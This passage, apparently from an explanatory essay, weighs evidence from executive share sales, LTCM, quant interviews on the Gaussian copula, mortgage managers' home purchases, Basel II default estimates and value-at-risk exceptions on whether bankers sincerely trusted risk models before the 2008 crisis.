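Fuld's sales look more suspicious because they rose from $20 million in 2004 to $99 million in 2005 and $109 million in 2006, but the rise may not reflect his view of Lehman's prospects. Both banks let executives sell most of their share awards after five years, and Lehman also gave its executives options they could exercise once the share price passed certain levels. A long-serving executive would therefore have had a lot to sell after several good years. Fuld still had 10.9 million shares in early 2008.

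Bhagat and Bolton's *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* did a similar calculation for the chief executives of 14 large institutions, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and AIG. Between 2000 and 2008, these executives made $1,771 million from trading their companies' shares and received $891 million in salaries and bonuses, a total of $2,662 million. They lost about $2,013 million on their remaining shares in 2008, which left them $649 million ahead. The chief executives of ten of the 14 institutions had taken out more than they lost.

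The result depends on the starting year. Counting from 2004, the same group took out $1,601 million but had a net loss of $412 million. Bhagat and Bolton preferred to start in 2000 because banks began issuing many more subprime securities around then.

Whether Fuld came out ahead also depends on what the money he took out is compared with. Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that he took out $523 million and had started with $301 million, so he was $222 million ahead. Bhagat and Bolton estimated that he took out $485 million and compared that with a loss of $796 million in 2008, so he was $311 million behind. Both calculations are reasonable, but the first measures how much richer Fuld became over the whole period, while the second measures whether his cash exceeded his losses in the crash.

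Bhagat and Bolton argued that if executives had not foreseen the risks, they would have lost money along with their shareholders. They took the executives' gains as a sign that pay had led them to gamble. This doesn't follow, because executives who sincerely trusted their models would also have drawn their pay and sold some shares every year, so they too could have made money overall by the time the bank failed. The gains do undermine the argument that bankers must have been sincere because the crash ruined them.

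Bhagat and Bolton's comparison with other banks is more informative. At the 14 institutions, the median chief executive's net sales over the period were 59.7 percent of the shares they held in 2000. The figure was 17.6 percent at 49 lenders that later took government rescue money and 4.0 percent at 37 that took none. This could mean that the heads of the most dangerous institutions were more eager to cash out. But executives who receive more shares as pay also have more to sell, and Bhagat and Bolton measured sales only against executives' initial holdings.

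### Did executives at riskier banks sell more?

If executives understood what their banks were holding, those at the riskiest banks had the most to fear. Researchers have therefore compared executives' sales across banks and looked at when they sold.

Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, studied 170 American banks. They measured how much of their own banks' stock top executives sold between January 2005 and March 2006, just before house prices peaked, and subtracted what the same group sold in 2004. Banks where this figure was one standard deviation higher had returns 7.33 percentage points lower during the crisis. Among banks with more real estate loans than the median, the difference was 13.33 points, or about a third of those banks' average loss. They found no significant link among banks with fewer real estate loans.

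The top group consisted of each bank's chair, chief executive, finance chief, operating chief and president. Sales by independent directors and less senior officers didn't predict how the bank would do. One would expect this if the top executives were acting on inside knowledge, but the other groups also sold much less, which makes any pattern in their trades harder to detect.

Peydró and colleagues considered whether the boom in pay could explain the sales, since banks with a lot of real estate might have paid their executives in more shares, leaving them with more to sell. The result became stronger when they excluded sales linked to options. It also held when they controlled for pay directly, but they could do this for only 44 banks.

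To explain why these executives would have sold so early if they were worried, Peydró and colleagues relied on a theory by Marin and Olivier. In this theory, insiders who expect a crash sell well in advance and then stop, either because they have sold as much as they can without raising suspicion or because they fear prosecution. As the theory predicts, sales between July 2006 and June 2007 had no significant link with returns in the crisis. But on this theory even an executive who sold nothing in the last year before a crash may have foreseen it, so the argument depends entirely on the earlier sales.

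Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, dated the change later. He found no difference before 2006 between insiders' trading at banks with high and low exposure to housing. From mid-2006, when house prices first fell, insiders at high-exposure banks were 20 percent more likely to sell than those at low-exposure banks. The difference was greater for chief executives than for other insiders. In his 2011 draft, which covered 100 banks, Cziraki estimated that chief executives of the banks that later performed worst sold about 9 percentage points more of their holdings in 2006 than those of the best performers.

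What the sales show about trust depends on when they began. If some executives were already selling in 2005 because they saw the danger, they doubted their banks' prospects while house prices were still rising and the models still looked right. If they began in mid-2006, they may have trusted the models until public news gave them a reason not to, then reacted before other investors because they knew what their banks owned. Cziraki favored the second account and argued in the draft that executives with perfect foresight would have sold more before house prices turned.

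Peydró and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their larger sample, their focus on top executives and a different statistical method. These could all matter, but the studies also differ on the later sales, which predicted returns in Cziraki's data but not in theirs. Until someone explains why, it is safer to say that some executives at exposed banks became uneasy before the crisis than to say exactly when.

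### Can both findings be right?

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that chief executives held on to their shares, while the other two studies found that some insiders' sales predicted trouble. These findings are compatible because Fahlenbrach and Stulz began following trades in January 2007, after the sales that mattered most in the other studies. They also described chief executives as a group, whereas the other studies compared one bank with another.

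Suppose the heads of ten safe banks each sell 1 percent of their shares, and the heads of ten risky banks each sell 5 percent. The chief executives have sold only 3 percent on average, but an investor could still identify every risky bank from the sales.

Even executives who sold because they were worried could have kept most of their shares, because the sales were small. At the median bank in Peydró and colleagues' sample, the top executives together sold shares worth 0.12 percent of the company over 15 months. In Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, which included more large banks, the median chief executive alone still owned 0.4 percent of the company at the end of 2006, not counting options.

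Most likely, some executives had doubts but few expected a catastrophe. An executive who was sure that the bank was about to fail would have wanted to sell far more than an extra tenth of their shares, although the law might have stopped them. Peydró and colleagues wrote that insiders "understood the excessive risk-taking in their banks", but small differences in sales can't establish that. The sales also don't show what executives doubted. Someone might sell because they expected house prices to fall, or thought the bank's shares were overpriced, and still trust the risk model's calculations.

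### What did the sellers do at their banks?

Peydró and colleagues found no later reduction in borrowing, real estate lending or dividends in 2006 or 2007 at banks whose executives had sold more shares. If the executives had sold because of a danger to the bank, one might expect them to have reduced the danger as well.

This is the most suggestive evidence of strategic cover in the share data. An executive who protected their own money but did not change the bank's lending would have been relying on the model only where other people bore most of the loss.

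But a worried executive might have changed nothing for other reasons. Peydró and colleagues pointed out that a bank can't quickly get out of loans it has already made, and that cutting the dividend would alarm investors. The executive might also have lacked the power to change the bank's course, or been unwilling to pull back while rival banks were still making money. A mild worry could lead someone to sell a few shares but not to overturn the bank's whole strategy.

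The measures were also broad. A bank could have got rid of its most dangerous mortgage securities without much change in its total borrowing or real estate loans. So the lack of a policy change doesn't prove that the sellers did nothing about the risks they understood best.

Executives' motives may also have changed over time. If Cziraki's dates are right, some executives may have trusted their models until the middle of 2006 and used them as cover afterwards. Their reason for still buying mortgage securities in 2007 would then differ from their reason for starting. The share data can't show whether this happened, partly because they cover only directors and senior officers. Cheng and colleagues' study of house purchases covered mid-level managers who worked with the securities.

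### The partners of Long-Term Capital Management

The partners who ran Long-Term Capital Management are a useful contrast because they had put so much of their own money into the fund. A speaker on the podcast Risk of Ruin said most had nearly all their wealth in the business. The partners relied on carefully researched models and avoided bets based on hunches, according to the London Review of Books' *Fear in the Markets*.

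Four LTCM partners had borrowed $43 million to invest more in the fund, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNNfn's *LTCM execs bet loans* (1998). Lawrence Hilibrand had borrowed $24 million and Hans Hufschmid $14.6 million, together about 90 percent of the total.

Borrowing to invest is much stronger evidence of belief than failing to sell. The chief executives in Bhagat and Bolton's study bought only about $36 million of their own companies' shares on the open market in nine years, excluding shares acquired through options. They bought more than $32 million of that in 2008, mostly after the government announced it would invest in large banks, and roughly $4 million in the eight years before. Almost none of them made the kind of bet that Hilibrand made. This doesn't show that they distrusted their banks, because executives who already received plenty of shares as pay had little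 reason to buy more.

Long-Term Capital Management's partners were confident enough to invest their own money in the fund. They lost all of it, and some went into personal debt, according to *Long-Term Capital Management (A), Rise and Fall* (Hoyt and Neale, 2001). Federal Reserve History's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* reports that fourteen firms rescued the fund by putting in $3.625 billion for a 90 percent stake. The partners had to keep running it on limited salaries with no bonuses.

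Early outside investors did much better. Most of those who joined in 1994 left with an average gain of about 18 percent a year, a spokesman for the rescuers said in CNN Money's *Pay back for LTCM* (1999). Many of LTCM's investors made money while its managers lost theirs, the reverse of Foster and Young's account of hedge funds, in which a manager with no skill can get rich while the investors lose their money.

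Strategic cover can't easily explain why the partners borrowed to invest in their own fund. A partner who knew that the models understated the risk of disaster could have earned fees on other people's money without adding their own. The fund therefore shows that genuine trust in models can be enough to cause a collapse, and that a large loss is not evidence that the people responsible were cynical. It also suggests that requiring executives to invest in their own firms won't protect those firms from a model the executives sincerely believe.

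The partners also knew the weaknesses of financial models well. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* notes that Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, whose work on pricing options helped found modern financial theory, were among those running the fund. Their theory assumed that a market always has plenty of buyers and sellers. Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge* reports that they carefully stated such limits in 1973. By 1998, the fund was so large that it and a few investment banks did most of the trading in some markets, and the assumption failed.

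People can therefore know exactly what a model assumes and still trust it with their own money. When investigators find a bank document that lists a risk model's flaws, they learn that someone knew about them, but the executives who read the document may still have thought the model was good enough to act on.

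## Who inside the banks believed the models?

The executives whose share trades are public rarely built or ran risk models. Banks left that to quants, specialists in mathematical modeling who usually had doctorates. Traders, accountants and risk controllers then used the quants' models, while other managers bought and sold mortgage securities with very little modeling. These people knew different things and had different reasons to speak up, so some could have trusted a model their colleagues distrusted.

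### What did the modelers think?

In *A device for being able to book P&L* (profit and loss), MacKenzie and Spears (2014) describe what quants thought of the Gaussian copula, the standard model of joint defaults. They drew on 114 interviews with people in the market, including 29 with quants. People interviewed after the crash might have claimed they had doubted the model all along, which MacKenzie and Spears treat as their main difficulty. But they had held some of the interviews, including eight with quants, before the summer of 2007.

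Five of those eight quants gave an opinion of the copula, although MacKenzie and Spears hadn't planned to ask for one. Four were critical. Three of them had helped to develop it, and the fourth had a rival model to promote. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, liked the copula because it was flexible and quick to compute, but admitted that it underestimated extreme events.

Four critics are a small sample, and a market upset in 2005 may have made them more critical. But quants made the same criticisms after the crisis, and the trade press had already reported one of these criticisms in 2005 and 2006.

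The most common complaint was that the model didn't fit market prices. All the tranches of a CDO depend on the same pool of debts, so a correct model should reproduce the price of every tranche from a single figure for correlation, the tendency of borrowers in that pool to default together. The Gaussian copula never did, and to match the market, quants had to enter a higher correlation for the super-senior tranche than for the middle ones, even though the borrowers were the same.

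Quants also disliked the copula model because it didn't show how to hedge. With a stock option, by contrast, a bank can in theory copy the payoff by continually trading the shares, and the cost of doing so determines the option's price. One quant said people called the copula "not a model but an elaborate interpolation", and agreed with them.

These criticisms concern how the model priced and hedged tranches. None of the quants whom MacKenzie and Spears quote from before the crisis predicted that the safest tranches would fail. These quants worked mainly on CDOs based on corporate debt, not mortgages.

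### Why did they keep using it?

Until about 2005, quants had no good alternative to the models they used for CDOs. Better models then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that adopted one, and it was a fairly small player in the market.

Part of the reason was that traders at different firms used the copula as a common language. They ran it backwards, entering a tranche's price to find the correlation that would produce it, and then used that correlation to compare tranches. A hedge fund manager explained that if a negotiation ran into the evening, the two sides could agree on a correlation of, say, 12 percent, go home, and work out the exact price from the next morning's market.

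Using correlations as a common language worked only if both sides had similar software. Two banks could enter the same correlation and get yields of, say, 0.99 and 1.01 percent, which was enough to spoil a deal. By 2006 traders were giving up the practice for standard products but kept it for complicated ones. So the need for a common language can't fully explain why banks stayed with the copula.

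Accountants and risk controllers gave quants a stronger reason to keep the market-standard model. Risk controllers could stop a trader whose position looked badly hedged, and they nearly always used that model to judge the hedging. Accountants compared their bank's valuations with other banks' through a monthly service called Totem. Each bank priced a set of hypothetical CDOs and then learned the others' answers. The easiest way to land near the average was to use the same model as everyone else.

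One quant reasoned in November 2007 that, while everyone else priced with the copula, the hedges recommended by a better model would look wrong and could lose money for years. The quant using that model would probably have left the bank before anyone saw that the hedges were right. J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the standard version of the copula, but the bank didn't use it for its own valuations until about a year later, when everyone else already did.

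### From sale price to bonus

The copula also determined when traders got paid. Most credit derivatives lasted between five and ten years, and many traders expected to change jobs before then. They wanted to book day-one profit so a trade's whole expected gain would count toward that year's bonus.

Regulators and auditors became wary of this practice after Enron, an energy company that had used it freely, went bankrupt in 2001. To book the profit at once, a bank now had to show that it had calculated the trade's value from observable figures and that the profit was reasonably certain, which in practice meant hedging the trade properly. Correlation isn't directly observable. But banks had started trading standardized CDO tranches, partly to solve this problem, and auditors accepted as "observed" the correlations that the copula produced from the tranches' prices.

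Suppose a bank sells a customer a ten-year CDO investment for $100 million, and the model values it at $95 million. These two values follow an example from one of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees, who described a deal sold for 100 and "really worth 95". The other figures are invented.

1. The trader hedges the deal in the proportions the copula recommends. The risk controllers run a similar model and approve.
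2. The accountants check that the correlation comes from market prices and that the bank's valuations are close to those of other banks.
3. The bank sets aside $1 million of the $5 million difference in case the hedges are imperfect.
4. It books the remaining $4 million as profit, and the trader receives 10 percent of it.

If the accountants had rejected the valuation, the bank would have had to book the profit gradually:

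| | Booked on day one | Spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the first year | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Trader's bonus in the first year | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Trader's total bonus after leaving in three years | $400,000 | $120,000 |

Suppose the trader has a more accurate model that also values the deal at $95 million, but the auditors don't recognize it. The profit is the same, yet a trader who leaves after three years is $280,000 worse off than with the copula. So the trader would prefer the copula even when both models give the same answer, because the auditors accept it.

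If the model is wrong, the bank finds out later. It might have to spend $102 million on hedges and payments over the ten years, losing $2 million on a trade for which it has already paid a $400,000 bonus. Much larger profits were possible when the market was young. An interviewee recalled deals sold for 100 that the bank's own system valued at about 70, and a single trade that made $20 million in profit.

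In January 2007 a quant who strongly doubted the copula said a model's main role in an investment bank was to be "a device for being able to book P&L". Without it, he said, the traders would leave for competitors.

### Was this strategic cover?

The quant's remark describes strategic cover, since he valued the copula for the profit it let the bank book. But auditors accepted it because it was the market standard, so he didn't need to deceive anyone about its popularity. Banks also had to pay their traders as quickly as their rivals did if they wanted to keep them.

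Quants also trusted the copula for the narrower purpose of predicting a tranche's price the next day, which it did well because most banks priced with it. A quant could therefore think it accurate enough for that purpose but useless for estimating how many borrowers would default over ten years. Bankers who said they trusted their models may have meant only that the models predicted prices well, but the safety of a bank that kept its tranches depended on the default estimates.

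The events of May 2005 are a good test of how far banks trusted the standard copula model. Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk, and a popular trade in CDO tranches went wrong for hedge funds and some banks. On some days the model couldn't reproduce market prices with any correlation figure, but banks kept using it. The same failure happened far more often after the summer of 2007, and quants responded by changing one assumption, that creditors always recover 40 percent of what a bankrupt company owes them.

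Keeping a model after such a failure suggests that the banks valued it for something besides its accuracy. Bonuses may have been one reason, but a new model would also have meant retraining traders, accountants and risk controllers. MacKenzie and Spears warn against explaining the crisis by self-interest alone.

### The mortgage desks

The quants who criticized the copula mostly worked in departments that survived the crisis. Those departments lost large sums, sometimes a billion dollars, but not the $20 billion to $50 billion that could destroy a global bank. MacKenzie and Spears trace losses on that scale to CDOs made of mortgage securities. Other desks often built these CDOs, which one quant described as "either less quanted or not quanted at all".

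Many of the people who put together mortgage CDOs left the analysis to the rating agencies. They could download Standard & Poor's software and check whether a planned CDO would get a large enough AAA tranche. The software at first assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same kind, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare; the firm had never had a model of its own.

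Other people studied the agencies' models closely to exploit them. Two interviewees had used optimization software to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a CDO a large AAA tranche. High yields usually mean high risk, so the two must have known the ratings missed some of the risk. But they could still have thought the AAA tranche was safe.

Goldman Sachs was a partial exception. It estimated defaults and correlations on mortgage CDOs from current market prices, while other banks used past defaults, and it began betting against subprime mortgages in late 2006. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that its use of market prices may help explain that bet, but lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved. If they are right, some bankers trusted a model enough to change course based on its results.

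### What did mortgage managers do with their own money?

The critics' doubts about the copula are little evidence of what mortgage staff thought of the housing market. To find out, Cheng and colleagues used public records to trace which homes the staff had bought and sold. Their sample was 400 managers who worked with mortgage securities, mostly vice presidents, senior vice presidents and managing directors. They drew it from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006.

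Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also got bigger bonuses in the boom, so including them helped separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of pay. The lawyers, matched to the managers by age and location, represented other well-paid people.

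Managers who expected a crash might have sold homes while prices were high. This is a demanding test of timing, because moving is expensive and nobody knows exactly when a bubble will burst. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested for caution by checking whether the managers at least avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners.

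| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers failed both tests. They sold no more than the other groups overall, and they increased their own exposure to house prices just before the crash. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers made about seven more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller difference between the managers and the lawyers could be. The managers had also bought more than the analysts in 2002, so they may have been keener buyers throughout, but people who expected a crash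 should have slowed their buying.

Bonuses might explain the purchases, since the average income of managers who bought homes rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But the managers did not buy cheaper homes relative to their incomes, as they should have if they had foreseen a crash and the end of their bonuses. In 2007 and 2008 they sold their recent purchases at a higher rate than the other groups, and the difference was concentrated among those who had lost their jobs. This suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

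The managers also did not shift the risk to their lenders. Their typical home loan stayed close to 80 percent of the purchase price throughout the period. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, so they couldn't rule out that some hedged by betting against housing shares, though this would have been costly and imperfect.

The managers who issued mortgage securities had the best chance to learn what was in them. Yet their home trades between 2000 and 2010 did about six percentage points worse than those of managers who bought such securities for investors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew a crash was coming and hid it from their customers.

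Cheng and colleagues acknowledge limits to the study. The managers were not top executives. They also weren't subprime borrowers, so their homes are evidence of what they thought about housing in general, not about the loans they were packaging. A manager could have thought subprime loans were bad and still paid a high price for a house in a wealthy suburb.

The averages could also hide a well-informed minority. If one manager in ten had foreseen the crash and bought nothing in 2005, while the rest bought at a rate of 13.4 per 100, the average would still have been 12.1. Cheng and colleagues mention e-mails from lawsuits in which people who worked on CDOs called the securities garbage. These e-mails are compatible with their finding because it describes the average manager.

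### How bad did the analysts think it could get?

Confidence in housing could rest on ignorance of what a fall would do. Gerardi and colleagues checked this by splitting the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The first term on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how fast prices change. An analyst who gets either one badly wrong will be surprised by how fast foreclosures change.

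Gerardi and colleagues tested what a modeler in 2005 could have predicted using only data through the end of 2004. They found that a modeler who knew how house prices would move could have predicted a large rise in foreclosures, though not its exact size. The usual data made this harder because they tracked loans rather than homeowners. A struggling borrower who refinanced twice and then defaulted appeared as two repaid loans and one default. Records that followed each homeowner from purchase to sale or foreclosure gave a better estimate, but Gerardi and colleagues saw no sign that the industry used them much.

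A report from August 2005, apparently Lehman's, estimated that a typical subprime deal would lose about 17 percent in a "meltdown" scenario. When Gerardi and colleagues wrote, market prices implied losses of 18.3 percent. The analysts were almost exactly right about how losses would respond to house prices.

But they gave the meltdown a probability of only 5 percent, and gave a 50 percent probability to a scenario in which prices rose 5 percent. The meltdown's 17 percent loss therefore added only 0.85 percentage points to the average expected loss, when it would have added 8.5 points at a probability of 50 percent. In the three most favorable scenarios, according to the passage quoted by Econlib (2013), losses ran from 1 to 6 percent, and even investors in the lower-rated tranches would have made money.

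These reports are better evidence of what analysts knew than of what they expected. Investment banks sold mortgage securities, so their analysts had a reason to call a crash unlikely even if they privately disagreed. They had no such reason to publish a loss figure as alarming as 17 percent, so they probably believed it.

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) go further in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* and reject the story that insiders deceived everyone else. They argue that investors acted sensibly given their beliefs about house prices, which turned out to be far too optimistic. Gerardi and Willen worked on both papers, so the second isn't independent support for the first. Even if no one deceived investors, bankers could still have used a model as cover inside their own firms.

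### Joseph Cassano's dollar

On August 9, 2007, with the mortgage market already in trouble, Joseph Cassano told investors on a call that he found it hard to see AIG losing a dollar on its CDO guarantees "within any kind of realm of reason" (quoted by Cheng and colleagues). AIG went on to lose about $33 billion on mortgage CDOs, by the figures MacKenzie and Spears cite.

He was reassuring investors, so his confidence alone proves little, but his wording is slightly more informative. Executives who mislead investors risk prosecution, so a cynic might have preferred vaguer words that would be easier to defend later. If a sincere executive was twice as likely as a cynical one to speak this boldly, an undecided observer should now favor sincerity by two to one, which is still far from proof.

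Cassano was also talking about the outcome of the deals, not about a model. He could have been confident because of a model's results, the AAA ratings, or his belief that the tranches below would absorb any plausible loss. He could also have been sincere about defaults but overlooked the danger of falling market prices, which can hurt a guarantor long before borrowers stop paying.

Others at AIG shared this confidence, at least in public. In AIG's *Q2 FY2007 Earnings Call Transcript* (2007), the chief risk officer, Bob Lewis, says the company's AAA and AA investments would be damaged only if house prices fell to "depression proportions" and defaults reached rates never seen before. He calls the recent fall in the investments' market prices temporary.

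Lewis also says that AIG's consumer lending business had foreseen some of the housing trouble and had slowed its mortgage lending from the third quarter of 2005. He had reason to present the company as prudent, but investors could check the slowdown. So part of AIG was acting on worries about housing while the company assured investors that its top-rated securities were safe. As at UBS, executives could worry about housing and still trust the top tranches.

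### Did risk officers trust the models?

Chief risk officers like Lewis were supposed to check models on behalf of the board. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes studied them at fifteen large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the crisis, so hindsight couldn't influence their answers. Eight were what she called quantitative enthusiasts, who thought models could handle more and more kinds of risk and wanted them to replace personal judgment. Seven were quantitative skeptics, who used models to spot trends and often overruled them.

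Mikes sorted the officers by their scores on a questionnaire. Anyone above zero counted as an enthusiast, so officers just above and just below zero may not have differed much. The officers disagreed most about operational risks, such as fraud or computer failures, and about threats to a bank's strategy. Half thought that models of these risks were "not helpful".

They did all agree that models could manage market risk, the danger of losing money when prices move, which is what value-at-risk measures. Those who had such models said the models were finished and running smoothly. So even the skeptics did not object in general to the type of model that failed at UBS. Mikes doesn't name the banks she studied, and she declined to say which group did better in the crisis.

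The strongest enthusiasts worked at banks with large investment banking businesses. These banks were the first to use value-at-risk, and they extended it to other risks during the 1990s. Their risk officers might have trusted models because they had used them successfully for years, or because doubting the models would have put them in conflict with the bank's most profitable business. Mikes's interviews aren't enough to distinguish these reasons.

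Some risk officers saw a problem in how models fed into pay. Several told Mikes that banks should calculate bonuses by spreading a trade's revenue over its life instead of counting it all at the start. But no bank could easily delay bonuses on its own, because its traders could take a cash offer from a rival.

### Could the doubts have reached the top?

A chief executive could have heard about the quants' doubts from the chief risk officer. Eight of the fifteen officers in Mikes's study were closely involved in their bank's major decisions, and of those eight, four were skeptics and four were enthusiasts. One skeptic described comparing a model's results with what experience suggested and investigating when the two disagreed. At a bank like that, doubts about a model had a fair chance of reaching the board. The enthusiasts gained influence by turning risk into numbers that the board could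 use to judge performance.

The usual checks wouldn't have revealed the quants' doubts. Suppose every bank used the copula to value a tranche at 95 when it was worth 80. The Totem comparison would have shown each bank that its price agreed with the others, and its accountants would have had nothing to report. Because this kind of check compares banks with one another, it can catch a trader who inflates a price but misses an error that the whole market shares.

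Banks' division of labor made matters worse. Quants in the derivatives department knew the copula's flaws but often had nothing to do with mortgage CDOs. The people who built those CDOs knew the mortgage market but relied on the rating agencies for the modeling. A bank could therefore employ both harsh critics of the copula and managers who were buying second homes, and no one had to reconcile the two views.

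Senior executives may not have known what their traders held. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, who in 2012 realized rather late that the bank's traders had built up a huge position in credit derivatives. An executive who hasn't heard about a position is unlikely to know the weaknesses of the model behind it.

None of this proves that the top executives were ignorant. The trade press had written about the copula's failure to fit market prices, and any executive could have asked a quant about it. The quant would probably have said that the model needed a different correlation for each tranche and gave no proper method for hedging. But a chief executive could have understood all of that and still kept believing that AAA mortgage securities were safe.

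## Did banks adjust their models to get the numbers they wanted?

Executives who trust a risk model accept its unwelcome results as well as its convenient ones, while those who use it as cover override or replace it when its results are inconvenient. Changing a model isn't necessarily suspicious, because every model has errors and a careful bank corrects them. But the corrections shouldn't nearly all go in the same direction. If errors are as likely to overstate risk as to understate it, the chance that at least nine out of ten corrections will lower the estimate is about 1 percent. This reasoning fails if the old model was too cautious, so researchers need to compare banks' estimates with later losses, or with estimates that nobody had a reason to distort.

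### German loans under two sets of rules

Regulators require banks to get a minimum share of their funding from shareholders. This money, called capital, absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks generally prefer to borrow, so they want the minimum to be low. In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II began letting large banks calculate part of the minimum with their own models. A bank estimated the probability that each company it lent to would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed. If a bank used the standard approach instead, the requirement for most company loans didn't depend on its own estimate.

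Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change using records from Germany's central bank. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach, but those 45 made about half of the loans. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time because supervisors first had to approve the model for each portfolio. The process could take up to five years.

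Before a portfolio was approved, the bank still had to report default estimates for its loans, but these didn't affect how much capital it needed. The same bank was therefore making some estimates that could cost it money and others that couldn't. Some companies also had loans from two of these banks, one that had moved its loan to the new approach and one that was still waiting for approval. Both were estimating the same company's chance of default, so their estimates should have been similar.

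But for the same company in the same year, estimates that affected required capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that didn't. Correcting this would raise the capital required for a typical loan without collateral from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09 per €100 lent. The table shows averages for all the 45 banks' loans from 2008 to 2012.

| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not affect capital |
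|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The default estimates that affected capital were too low in all five years. The gap between estimated and actual defaults ranged from 0.3 percentage points in 2010 to 1.5 points in 2008. The recession could explain an error in 2008, since banks estimate defaults from past data, but the gap remained after the German economy recovered. The estimates that didn't affect capital were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

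Banks also underestimated default risk most where doing so saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises steeply with the probability of default for very safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the probability of default at 0.06 percent on average, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted. Using the actual rate would have raised the required capital from €1.90 to €6.10 per €100. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times as common as estimated.

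Honest mistakes could produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by their estimates puts many accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But Behn and colleagues also found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with more, which sorting can't explain. They calculated that using actual default rates would have required the banks to hold €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent.

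### Did the lenders know?

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimates for existing loans after those loans moved to the new approach, which suggests that managers did not go back and reduce those estimates once they began to matter. The underestimation came mainly from new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before.

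One possible reason is that banks left out unfavorable information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. Supervisors would have trouble noticing the omission, and nobody would have to enter a false number.

The interest rates suggest that someone at the banks knew about the extra risk. On loans to the same company in the same year, the banks whose estimates affected capital charged 1 to 2 percentage points more than the other banks, even though their estimates of default risk were lower. A bank that believed its lower estimate should have charged less. For example, if a bank expects to lose 45 percent of a loan when the borrower defaults, it must charge 0.45 percentage points of interest to cover its expected losses when the probability of default is 1 percent, and 0.9 points when it is 2 percent.

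That difference is too large to reflect hidden default risk alone. By the same arithmetic, it would imply an extra default probability of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, far more than the banks' average underestimate. Some of the difference probably came from other features of the loans, such as their length. Behn and colleagues also had to work out the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and their within-company comparison used only 1,677 observations.

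The low estimates could also have an innocent explanation. Suppose five banks honestly assess a company whose true probability of default is 2 percent, and their estimates are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 percent. The most optimistic bank needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and win the loan. The official records then show an estimate of 1 percent, half the true figure, although the five banks were right on average. Behn and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but a bank that won business through optimism should have charged less interest, and these banks charged more.

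The rules may also have stopped banks from using what they knew about borrowers. Loan officers could override a model's estimate, but frequent overrides might lead supervisors to question the model. An officer who had doubts about a borrower might have charged a higher interest rate without changing the estimate. Behn and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main cause, because capital requirements matched losses even less closely under a version of the rules that gave banks more freedom.

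Even if loan officers set loan prices that reflected their doubts about the official estimates, their chief executive could still have believed those estimates. The study also doesn't show that anyone chose a false figure, and Behn and colleagues stress that they aren't accusing the banks of outright fraud.

An executive might also approve a low figure for the regulator but rely on a more accurate one when making decisions. Supervisors tried to prevent this by approving only models that a bank had already used internally for at least three years. Even so, the interest rates suggest that lenders also used information the official estimates left out.

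### Value-at-risk when capital runs short

A loan can take years to go bad, but a bank knows within a day whether its trading losses have exceeded its value-at-risk. Regulators call a day when they have an exception. Losses should exceed a 99 percent value-at-risk on 1 percent of days, which is about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. Taking bigger risks should raise the value-at-risk and leave the expected number of exceptions unchanged, so a bank with many exceptions has probably set its value-at-risk too low.

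Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They compared each bank with itself at other times and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. They roughly calculated that such a bank was understating its value-at-risk by about 20 percent.

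The way regulators set capital for trading helps explain why a bank might do this. In simplified form,

required capital = multiplier × √10 × one-day value-at-risk

The multiplier starts at 3 and can rise to 4 if the bank has too many exceptions. Suppose a bank's true one-day value-at-risk is $100 million:

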